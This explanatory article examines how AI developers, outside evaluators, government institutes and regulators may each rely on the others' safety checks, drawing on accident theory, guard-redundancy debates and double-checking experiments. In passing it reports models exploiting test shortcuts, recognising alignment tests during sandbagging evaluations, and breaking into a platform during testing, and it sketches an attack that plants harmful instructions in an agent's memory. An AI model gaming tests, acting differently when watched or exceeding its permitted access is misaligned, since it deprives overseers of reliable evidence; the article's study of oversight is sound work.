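# Mutual deference among AI developers, third-party evaluators and regulators

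## Who checks frontier AI, and the worry that each checker relies on the others

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. When a company builds one, its own safety staff check whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold against people who try to bypass them. Outside testing organisations, government institutes and regulators also do some of this work. The arrangement grew piecemeal out of company promises, private contracts and, more recently, law.

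If four checkers each miss one fault in five, and their misses are independent, only one fault in 625 gets past them all. More can get through if the checkers rely on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that backups protect against random failures, and that trust in a backup can lead people to discount other precautions. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first. The same thing could happen between the organisations that check AI. An evaluator might skip a test because it assumes the company has run it, when the company skipped it because it expected the evaluator to run it. Experiments on double-checking in other fields give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

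### The four kinds of checker

The developer, which includes the company that trains the model and its internal safety team, has the most access. It holds the training records, the model, and the logs of how its staff use the model before release. It also decides whether to release the model.

Developers publish two kinds of document about this work, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and sets out what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples, and a California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish one. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for a particular model. The quality of these documents varies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk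 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such documentation as uneven and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An outsider who wants to know what a developer tested usually has to start from these documents, which the developer writes itself.

Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are separate from both the developer and the government. They test models or review a developer's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Evaluators get deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published.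 The paper argues for more auditing, and some of its authors work for organisations that would supply it, including METR and Apollo, though these organisations also have first-hand knowledge of the current arrangements. An evaluator can decline a job or publish a complaint, but it cannot force a developer to hand anything over.

Government institutes test models but have no general power to license or ban them. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They see what developers agree to show them, and the UK institute has publicly said it is not responsible for release decisions.

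Regulators have legal force behind them, most clearly the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. However, a developer does not need the office's approval before releasing a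 model.

The AI Office may be able to see less in practice than its powers suggest. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising AI models by 2030. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

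| Checker | What it sees | What it can compel | Does it decide on release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training, internal use, all test results | Changes to its own models and practices | Yes |
| Third-party evaluator | Public products; under contract, whatever the developer grants | Nothing beyond the contract | No |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to show | Nothing in general | No |
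| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Published documents; further documents and model access on demand | Information, access, corrective measures, fines | Not in advance; it can restrict or recall a model afterwards |

### Shared control in Leveson's accident model

Nancy Leveson, one of the three engineers who made the argument about backups, sets out a general account of how arrangements like this fail in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Her account, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older accident models trace a chain of component failures, each causing the next. In STAMP, legislators, regulators, managers, operators and machines form a hierarchy in which each level imposes constraints on the one below ("the reactor must stay under this temperature") and receives feedback on whether they hold. Each controller acts on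 its own model of the process. An accident happens when the controls together fail to enforce a constraint, which can happen even when every component did what it was designed to do.

Leveson's classification of causes includes poor coordination among several controllers. Drawing on the work of Jacques Leplat, she distinguishes overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, from boundary areas, where their separate processes meet. In an overlap area, the controllers may work against each other, or one may rely on the other. In a boundary area, responsibility is often poorly defined. Leplat gives the example of a steelworks where a signal showing transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. He also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical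 incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, though such areas made up only a small share of the work.

Her account of a lost Milstar satellite comes closer to AI testing. In 1999 an engineer was preparing the load tape, the file of mission-specific numbers for the launch vehicle's flight software, and entered one constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. With that value the software registered almost no roll, the upper stage began to tumble, and the satellite ended up in a useless low orbit. Plenty of people had tested this software:

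- Honeywell wrote and tested the part that used the constant, but did not have the actual tape.
- Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, ran its system tests with a simulation file built from the correct design values.
- Analex, an outside firm, handled independent verification. Its Denver office tested with default values. Its Cleveland office verified the design value, which was right.
- Lockheed's quality assurance staff confirmed that the sign-off report carried the proper signatures.

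Leveson writes, "Nobody tested the load tape, and everyone thought someone else was doing it." The case resembles that of AI because it involved a developer, an outside tester whose plan the developer had approved, and government offices above them, each with a real task.

The gap in Milstar's checks is well documented, but it is plausible but unproven that any of these groups did less work because of the others. Lockheed's laboratory and Analex's Denver office could both have run their simulations with the real values, but believed this was impossible. The Air Force programme office had no full-time staff on the software because it considered the software mature and free of past problems. Leveson suggests that the engineer who compared the printed numbers may have taken less care because he did not know that no later test would use the tape. She labels a similar idea about launch managers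 as speculation.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends STAMP for AI but lists as an open question whether its usefulness will transfer. One difference in AI is that an evaluator or a government institute is mostly part of the feedback, in STAMP's terms. It can measure and report, but only the developer and, to a degree, the regulator can act. A developer therefore relies on an evaluator for information, while an evaluator often relies on the developer's promise to do something later.

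The badly defined boundary between responsibilities is easier to recognise. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concludes that the parties share responsibility for AI systems according to their roles, but leaves others to work out how to divide it.

### Mutual deference and justified reliance

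Mutual deference means that two or more checkers each do less or decide less because each believes another is the real check. For example, a checker that decides less might run every test it planned but let a worrying result pass because it expects someone else to make the real judgement.

Relying on another party's checks is not a fault in itself. A government institute with specialists in biological weapons may know things a software company does not, and it would be wasteful for every party to repeat the others' work. Reliance is justified when a party first establishes that the other's check covers the matter and was done well. Justified reliance and mutual deference can look identical from outside, because in both cases a checker leaves some of the checking to someone else, but they differ in what the checker found out before doing so. Reliance can also be one-way, as when a regulator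 relies on a developer that is doing its full share, which may be unwise but is not mutual deference.

Mutual deference leaves a danger unexamined when three conditions hold together. Call the parties A and B.

1. Reduced effort: A does or decides less because B checks.
2. A gap in coverage: B's check does not cover what A assumes it covers.
3. A closed chain: B in turn relies on A, or on a third party that relies on one of them, and nobody outside this circle covers the matter.

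Any of these can occur alone. Reduced effort that leaves no gap is just efficiency. If there is a gap but A would not have run the test anyway, it is an ordinary oversight. A and B have been careless but lucky if the chain stays open because some regulator or stubborn engineer does check.

A hypothetical release illustrates all three. A developer is about to launch a model that can work on a customer's computer for days. Late in development, the developer adds a memory that lets the model keep notes from one session and read them in the next. This creates a new risk, because someone could plant a harmful instruction in the notes a little at a time, so that no single session contains anything the safeguards would refuse.

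The developer's safety team had set aside two weeks to attack the safeguards with the model's memory switched on. When the company hired an outside evaluator to test "long-running tasks", the team assumed this included the memory and moved its people to biological risks, where it was short-staffed. But the evaluator received a version without memory. It listed this among the limitations in its report, along with the developer's assurance that the company would test the finished product. A government institute tested the model with its safeguards off to measure how much it could help a hacker in the worst case. The regulator's small staff saw internal, external and government testing listed in the system card, and spent the month on another company whose card listed none. The company released the model without anyone having tested whether an attack through its memory could get past the safeguards.

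Each of these choices is defensible. The safety team and the regulator both cut back because of somebody else's check. The safety team was counting on the evaluator to test the model's memory, but the evaluator's version lacked that feature. The evaluator in turn relied on the developer, which made the reliance circular. The institute was not deferring to anyone, because it was working on something else and would have run the same tests whoever else was involved. One message from the safety team asking whether the evaluator's version had the memory switched on would have revealed the problem while there was still time to test.

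### What would count as evidence

Showing that a party reduced its effort requires a comparison with what it would have done otherwise. Useful evidence would include a developer's testing hours before and after it hired an evaluator, or its effort on risks that the evaluator covers compared with risks that the evaluator does not. An internal message cancelling a test because the evaluator will run it would be stronger evidence. Even then, there are other possible explanations for reduced testing, such as deadlines.

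A document that disclaims responsibility does not prove that the organization behind it is relying on others to do the checking. A government institute that says it does not decide on releases may be testing as hard as it can, while a company that accepts full responsibility in its safety framework may be cutting corners. The disclaimer is still useful because other parties can learn from it what they should not assume.

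To establish a gap in coverage, a researcher needs evidence of what A believed B had tested and what B actually tested. Evaluators' reports can show what B tested. Evidence of A's belief is harder to find, and without it, A may have known about the gap and accepted it. The private contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe would often settle this question if outsiders could read them.

A closed chain, in which every checker relies on another, is the hardest to show, because one overlooked person doing the work would break it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the map needed to show one. The researchers used public documents to reconstruct the controls that a generic developer places on AI agents inside the company, and looked for a named person or body responsible for each. Four control actions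 had none: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, ordering a pause or restriction, and reporting incidents. They also found a named authority for widening a deployment but none for narrowing one. They caution that the owners may exist but go unmentioned. Their map also covers only the developer, so it cannot show whether an evaluator, an institute or a regulator has taken on any of the four actions.

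## How adding a checker can lower the chance of catching a fault

An extra checker adds its own effort but may lead the others to try less hard. Whether the group catches more faults than one checker would alone depends on how much the others cut back.

### How much effort a group can afford to lose

Suppose that n checkers each catch a fault with probability p, and that their misses are independent. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Together they catch it with probability

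1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.8, one checker catches 80 percent of faults and two catch 96 percent. Now suppose that sharing the task lowers each checker's probability from p to q. The group does worse than one checker at full effort when 1 − (1 − q)^n is less than p, which rearranges to

q < 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

When checkers miss faults independently, their effort has to fall a long way to cancel the benefit of redundancy. If one checker working alone catches 80 percent of faults, two checkers match that when each catches about 55 percent, and four match it when each catches about 33 percent. Two checkers who each slip from 80 to 60 percent still catch 84 percent between them. If they slip to 50 percent, they catch only 75 percent, which is worse than the one checker working alone.

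Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of adding checkers. Suppose 10 percent of faults are invisible to every checker, for instance because a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A checker who catches 80 percent of all faults therefore catches eight-ninths of the visible ones. Two such checkers at full effort catch 89 percent of all faults, compared with 96 percent if they were independent, and adding more checkers cannot raise the total above 90 percent. The break-even value of q also rises, from 0.55 to 0.60 for two checkers and from 0.33 to 0.38 for four.

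How much people's misses overlap depends on the task. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a letter T among degraded Ls and showed them the same displays twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times should equal the product of the two miss rates, and it mostly did. This result is encouraging for the practice of having two people read the same X-ray. Misses may overlap more when evaluators test an AI model, because those who start from the same system card can easily share its omissions.

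### Why a checker might hold back

The arithmetic assumes that effort falls. One explanation for the fall is the volunteer's dilemma, from game theory. Suppose that n parties each gain a benefit b if at least one of them investigates a worrying test result, and that each party that investigates bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. A party on its own will always investigate, because b − c is greater than zero. When others could investigate, it would prefer one of them to do it.

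Let r be the probability that any one party does nothing. A party that investigates gets b − c for certain. A party that does nothing gets b unless all n − 1 of the others also do nothing, which is worth b(1 − r^(n−1)) on average. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where everyone randomises with the same probability, these two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise every party would simply choose the better one. That gives r^(n−1) = c/b, and the probability that nobody investigates is

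r^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost of investigating is a fifth of the benefit, a lone party would always investigate. With two parties, the chance that nobody investigates is 4 percent. It rises to about 12 percent with four parties and approaches 20 percent as the group grows.

The game has other equilibria in which one particular party always investigates and the rest never do. The failures occur because the parties have not settled whose job it is to investigate. The two steelworks departments were in roughly this position when each waited for the other to repair a signal.

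In the volunteer's dilemma a party either acts or does not, whereas Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, lets each member of a team choose how thoroughly to look for a fault. All members suffer the same penalty if it gets through. As the team grows, each member looks less thoroughly, because colleagues have already reduced the risk and further effort reduces it by less. Whether the team as a whole does worse depends on how the effort required rises with thoroughness. If every hour of searching takes the same effort and halves the chance of missing the fault, teams of any size will put in the same total number of hours and be equally likely to find it. Larger teams do better if people tire, so that a tenth hour takes more effort than a first, but worse if later hours are more productive, as they might be for an evaluator who needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work.

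Some of this fits AI oversight. Catching a serious fault before release benefits everyone, testing takes money and staff time, and one party usually cannot tell how thoroughly another has checked. But the parties have different powers. An evaluator can investigate a model but cannot delay its launch, so one volunteer may not be enough. The costs and benefits are also unequal, since the developer earns money from releasing the model and the regulator does not.

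The parties also talk to each other and meet again with every new model, so they can agree who will test what and remember who let them down last time. In the volunteer's dilemma, such an agreement is enough to reach an equilibrium in which a named party always acts. The 4 and 12 percent figures therefore indicate only the direction of the effect of adding parties when nobody has divided up the work, not how often AI checks fail.

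### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. One reason he gave is what he calls social shirking, in which guards relax because they know others are on duty.

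He also worried about common-mode errors, single faults that defeat all the backups at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so one accident could cut them all. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider working for the attackers, and each new recruit increases the chance of hiring one. Finally, managers may overcompensate, taking on more dangerous work because they feel well protected. Challenger's managers did something similar when they took comfort from a second O-ring.

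Norman thinks shirking helped to destroy NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft. But he offers no evidence that any of them looked less carefully because others were also reviewing it. They could also have missed the fault because none of their reviews involved looking at the switches.

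Sagan put numbers on shirking by supposing that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much hangs on that assumption. Bunn tried letting each added guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, which means that individual effort shrinks but never reaches zero. Putting these assumptions into the detection formula gives the following percentages for the whole force:

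| Guards | Minus 15 points per added guard | Times 0.85 per added guard | Times 0.95 per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 83 | 90 | 97 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 99 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | 99 |

Even under Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard helps. Adding a third starts to do harm, but the force does worse than a single guard only once it has at least five. Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible, because people experienced in securing such sites often employ many guards and evidently do not find that everyone stops working.

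Bunn also points out that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It could also post guards in pairs wherever a lone traitor could do great damage. Something similar may hold for AI if an evaluator is more willing to report an unwelcome result when a regulator is there to act on it.

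There was no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, but noted that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a site that hires guards whenever its security seems too low. With shirking alone, the site needed more guards for the same protection, but security did not collapse. Common-mode error made the system backfire. As the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it, more infiltrators got in and security fell, so the managers hired still more guards. Shirking made this worse because weaker guards led to more hiring and therefore more infiltrators. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the site more vulnerable to one.

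Shirking does little harm in the simulation partly because of how it is modelled. In Ghaffarzadegan's conference version, a guard's effectiveness falls to 0.7 when the force is 1.2 times its normal size and to 0.55 at double the normal size, but never lower. If the normal force is ten, twelve guards do the work of 8.4 and twenty do the work of eleven, so a little redundancy weakens the force and a lot strengthens it slightly. Sagan's version collapses because individual effort can fall to zero, whereas here enough hiring always makes up for shirking. An AI release involves a handful of checkers, so the effect of the first few additions matters more than what would happen with twenty.

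Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. This objection applies more strongly to AI, because a government institute that measures a model's hacking ability cannot replace a regulator that can order a recall. Anyone who counts them as two layers of the same protection overestimates the backup available.

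### Experiments with people who share a check

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. A group at the Technical University of Berlin has spent years looking for it in safety checks.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system by opening the raw data behind each of its 144 diagnoses. Some participants did this alone. The experimenters introduced the others to a partner and told them that both were responsible for the checking and that only their joint result would count.

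People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people in pairs checked 85 each. The effect size (a partial eta-squared of 0.13) is just under what psychologists conventionally call large. Pairs checked 125 diagnoses between them, counting any that either partner had checked, which was not significantly different from the 112 that one person checked alone.

A lone worker checked 78 percent of the diagnoses. Two partners working independently would match that if each checked 53 percent, and each checked slightly more, 59 percent. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for pairs. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many faults they caught.

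*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) compared how many failures people caught when monitoring alone and in pairs. When pairs expected only their team to be evaluated, each member found 25 percent fewer failures than a person working alone, and the partners' combined result was no better than one person's. Members of pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment each monitored about as well as a person working alone, so together they did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had also found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing.

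In all three studies the partners worked at the same time. AI checks often happen in sequence, with a developer testing first and an outsider second, so experiments on sequential checks resemble them more closely. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two such experiments, which Cymek and Manzey ran in 2022, again with a simulated chemical plant. Neither checker loafed when the second could not see the first one's results. When the results were visible and the first checker had been highly reliable, the second put in substantially less effort. These participants did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks, unlike a safety team that drops one test to work on another. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

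Cymek's own experiments used a task modelled on reading mammograms. In the blinded experiment, 60 people searched 320 blurred images for a rare letter E, either alone or as the supposed first or second member of a pair, without seeing the partner's marks. People in pairs searched for as long, and covered as much of each image, as people working alone. People working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets. Pairs found 70.9 percent, slightly more than the formula's prediction of about 64 percent for two independent people of that ability. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

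In the other experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second inspector in each pair seeing the first inspector's marks. The second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than the first, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still did better than people working alone.

*Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also reports a benefit from keeping checkers separate. Corbett and Munneke found that combining the judgements of people who did not know they were working together greatly improved the detection of rare items in simulated airport and mammogram screening.

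A partner's reliability seems to affect a checker's effort more than simply having a partner does. In one study Cymek describes, people who proofread a document after someone else spent less time on it and missed more errors when the previous reader had been very reliable, but not when that reader had been careless. In another study, inspectors who expected a second inspection to follow found as many flaws in copper components as inspectors working alone. These results suggest that people who check after a reliable checker are more likely to slack off than people who check first.

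Loafing can also be hard to see. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had supposedly inspected and marked them. The robot was right for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent the same time searching, covered about the same area and said they had tried hard. The paper suggests that people following the robot may have kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. Loafing is hard to separate from ordinary overtrust in a machine here, since only one group had watched the robot get everything right.

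### Double checks in hospitals

In many hospitals, two nurses must check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that this lowers error rates or harm compared with a check by one nurse. Most of the studies it reviewed did not establish whether the two checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* explains that many double checks are "primed", meaning that one nurse tells the other what to expect and the other confirms it. A completed form does not show whether the check was primed or independent.

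A randomised trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested pairs in which each nurse checked separately. In 41 simulated sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked 1,160 doses, some with planted errors. Single nurses caught 66.3 percent of the errors and pairs caught 77.7 percent. After adjustment, the pairs' detection rate was 11 percent higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 21 percent. Pairs took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

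The whole benefit of double checking came from experienced nurses. Among those with less than five years in the job, double checks caught 67 percent of errors and single checks caught 73 percent. This is consistent with a second checker doing harm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There was also direct evidence of loafing, since these early-career nurses detected 26 percent more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. This differs from the Berlin experiments, in which the first checker did not slacken, and suggests that junior staff may rely on the person who checks after them.

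The table below compares the results with what two people would achieve if each worked as well as someone alone and their misses were independent. The last column gives this expected result, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^2, where p is the figure for one person. All figures are percentages.

| Task | One person | Two people | Two people, if independent and at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an automated plant, team result only | 78 | 87 | 95 |
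| Searching images, partner's marks hidden | 40 | 71 | 64 |
| Nurses checking medicines, all | 66 | 78 | 89 |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73 | 67 | 93 |
| More experienced nurses | 63 | 83 | 86 |

Experienced nurses came close to the detection rate expected if both nurses checked independently. The others may have fallen short because of loafing or because both nurses overlooked the same difficult errors, and we cannot distinguish these explanations from the detection rate alone. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had earlier found that pairs of nurses caught more planted errors than single nurses, though many pairs still missed them. A second person usually helps, but less than the formula predicts. None of these experiments clearly shows that adding a checker made detection worse.

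### From individuals to organisations

The participants in these experiments were individuals deciding from moment to moment how hard to look, whereas an organisation's effort depends on budgets, staffing and deadlines. A safety lead who moves people off a test because the company has hired an evaluator is making a deliberate decision, not losing concentration. Colleagues can challenge that decision, and it may leave a record. Organisations also have contracts and reputations to protect, which gives some of them stronger reasons to be thorough than a student earning €15 for an afternoon.

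The percentages therefore don't measure how much testing a developer drops when it brings in an outsider. Cymek and colleagues suspect that laboratory experiments underestimate loafing, because participants assume that someone is watching them. But the experiments could also overestimate it, because participants could not ask each other what they had tested, as companies can. Researchers have seldom been able to randomise whole organisations. A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat came close, but it mainly changed who chose and paid the auditors, so it tested a different cause of weak checking.

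The experiments suggest when relying on another checker becomes risky. People reduced their effort most clearly when they could see the work of a partner who had been reliable so far, or when nobody would evaluate their own contribution. Both conditions can arise in AI oversight. An official reading a system card full of reassuring results is much like an inspector looking at images that a good colleague has already marked. If the model later causes harm, it may be impossible to tell whose check should have caught the fault.

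In the robot experiment, the students who worked after the robot put in as many hours as those who worked alone but found fewer defects. An investigator who compared a developer's testing hours before and after it hired an evaluator could therefore find no change, even if the developer's team had begun to miss more faults. To detect that kind of loafing, someone would have to plant known faults in a model and compare how many the team finds when it believes an outsider is also looking with how many it finds when it believes it is working alone.

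## What developers do with outside testing

An outside test can prevent harm before a release only if someone at the developer sees the result and can change the model or delay the launch. Developers control most of this process. They usually choose the testers and decide what to give them, and then they weigh the results alongside their own.

### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside organisations to test early versions of its models before launch. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Outside testers examined whether GPT-5, released in August 2025, could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory biology experiments or attack computer systems. Some received versions with fewer safeguards,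 and some could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. More recently, OpenAI promised that "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" of its choosing would test its Astra model.

The GPT-5 testers also received some of OpenAI's own results, which showed them where the model had improved. Such results can help an outsider with little time decide where to look, but they could also make the outsider less careful. In the Berlin experiments, some second inspectors checked less carefully when they could see the work of a reliable first inspector.

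The developer's own staff assess the results of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry association, describes the usual process. An internal team tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute evidence at either stage.

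The developer has to use judgement, because an outside score can overstate or understate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. METR's first calculation for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A test can also make a model look safer than it is by limiting the number of tokens (units of text) the model can process. In the UK AISI's simulated network attacks, raising that limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

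Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test. Anyone who saw only the score would have trusted it too much.

A developer may be right to discount an outside result, but readers of the system card can rarely judge for themselves. Outside results most often reach the public through system cards, and Brundage and colleagues found that these often mention evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

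None of these arrangements gives an outside tester a veto. OpenAI gave examples to explain how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. In one, biologists tried their own scenarios on a model that refused nothing. They scored how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI added the scores to its overall assessment. No outside result delayed or canceled a launch in any of the examples, although a company might well postpone a launch without announcing why.

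A tester who disagrees with the decision could go public, but the contract may prevent it. OpenAI's published sample terms require testers to get its written approval before publishing research. They also treat anything a tester learns from an unreleased version of a model as confidential. This restriction can continue after the model launches if the tester worked on an early version that was never released. The terms allow disclosures required by law or court order, so a regulator with the power to demand information could sometimes learn what the public could not. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular.

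Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The same paper warns about exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings private and disclose only that a review took place. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends sending the full report to an oversight body as well as to the company. The oversight body would then know what the company had learned before the company decided what to do.

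### What the safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks can give outside testing influence over what developers do. If an evaluator shows that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, and the developer accepts the finding, the developer must strengthen security and safeguards under its own policy, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains.

Developers' promises to seek evidence from outside testing are conditional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for outside evaluation "when available and feasible". That condition might not be met for innocent reasons. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. But feasibility also depends on the time left before launch, and OpenAI sets the launch date.

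Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more emphasis on outside review of the company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it considers the risk justified, and aims to have credible independent parties review them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 (February 2026) required such a review only when the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had "significantly redacted" the published report.

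The first condition is very hard to meet. In version 3.4, from July, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably involve automated research. At that point Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested expert party review its reports.

The redaction condition makes sense if the reviewer's job is to see what the public cannot. But when a report is mostly unredacted, anyone can check it and no particular person is responsible for doing so, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Anthropic (2026) partly addressed this in April by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The policy does not require the Trust to request one.

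Anthropic also says in its policy that it thinks the best way to put its industry-wide safety recommendations into practice is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic makes those decisions about its own models. Since it says so openly, a regulator has no reason to assume that an outside reviewer has already approved a release.

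Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that as a group the five frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Some frameworks promise much less than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one policy zero on whether outsiders vet its plans for testing safeguards and zero on whether they repeat the tests.

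If a developer's framework does not specify in advance which test results would stop a release, outside evaluators have to persuade people who may already be committed to launching. To do that, they need to know who has the authority to stop the release.

### The developers' case for supplementary testing

Developers say that outside testing should not replace their own. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. It argues that internal teams know their systems and how they were built, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and different methods. Repeating every test would take a lot of time and computing power, and some tests involve company secrets or equipment that a developer cannot safely share.

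The forum distinguishes three uses of outside testing:

- **Confirmation.** Outsiders rerun the developer's tests, or review its methods and reasoning.
- **Robustness.** Outsiders examine the same safety claim using methods of their own.
- **Supplementation.** Outsiders provide expertise the developer lacks, or extra staff during busy periods.

Outsiders who rerun a developer's test to confirm its result sometimes find errors in the original code, or find that a small change in wording alters the result. They cannot confirm a test that the developer never ran, so this kind of outside testing does not justify the developer dropping its own tests. Robustness testing also works best when both parties test, because it compares the results of two methods.

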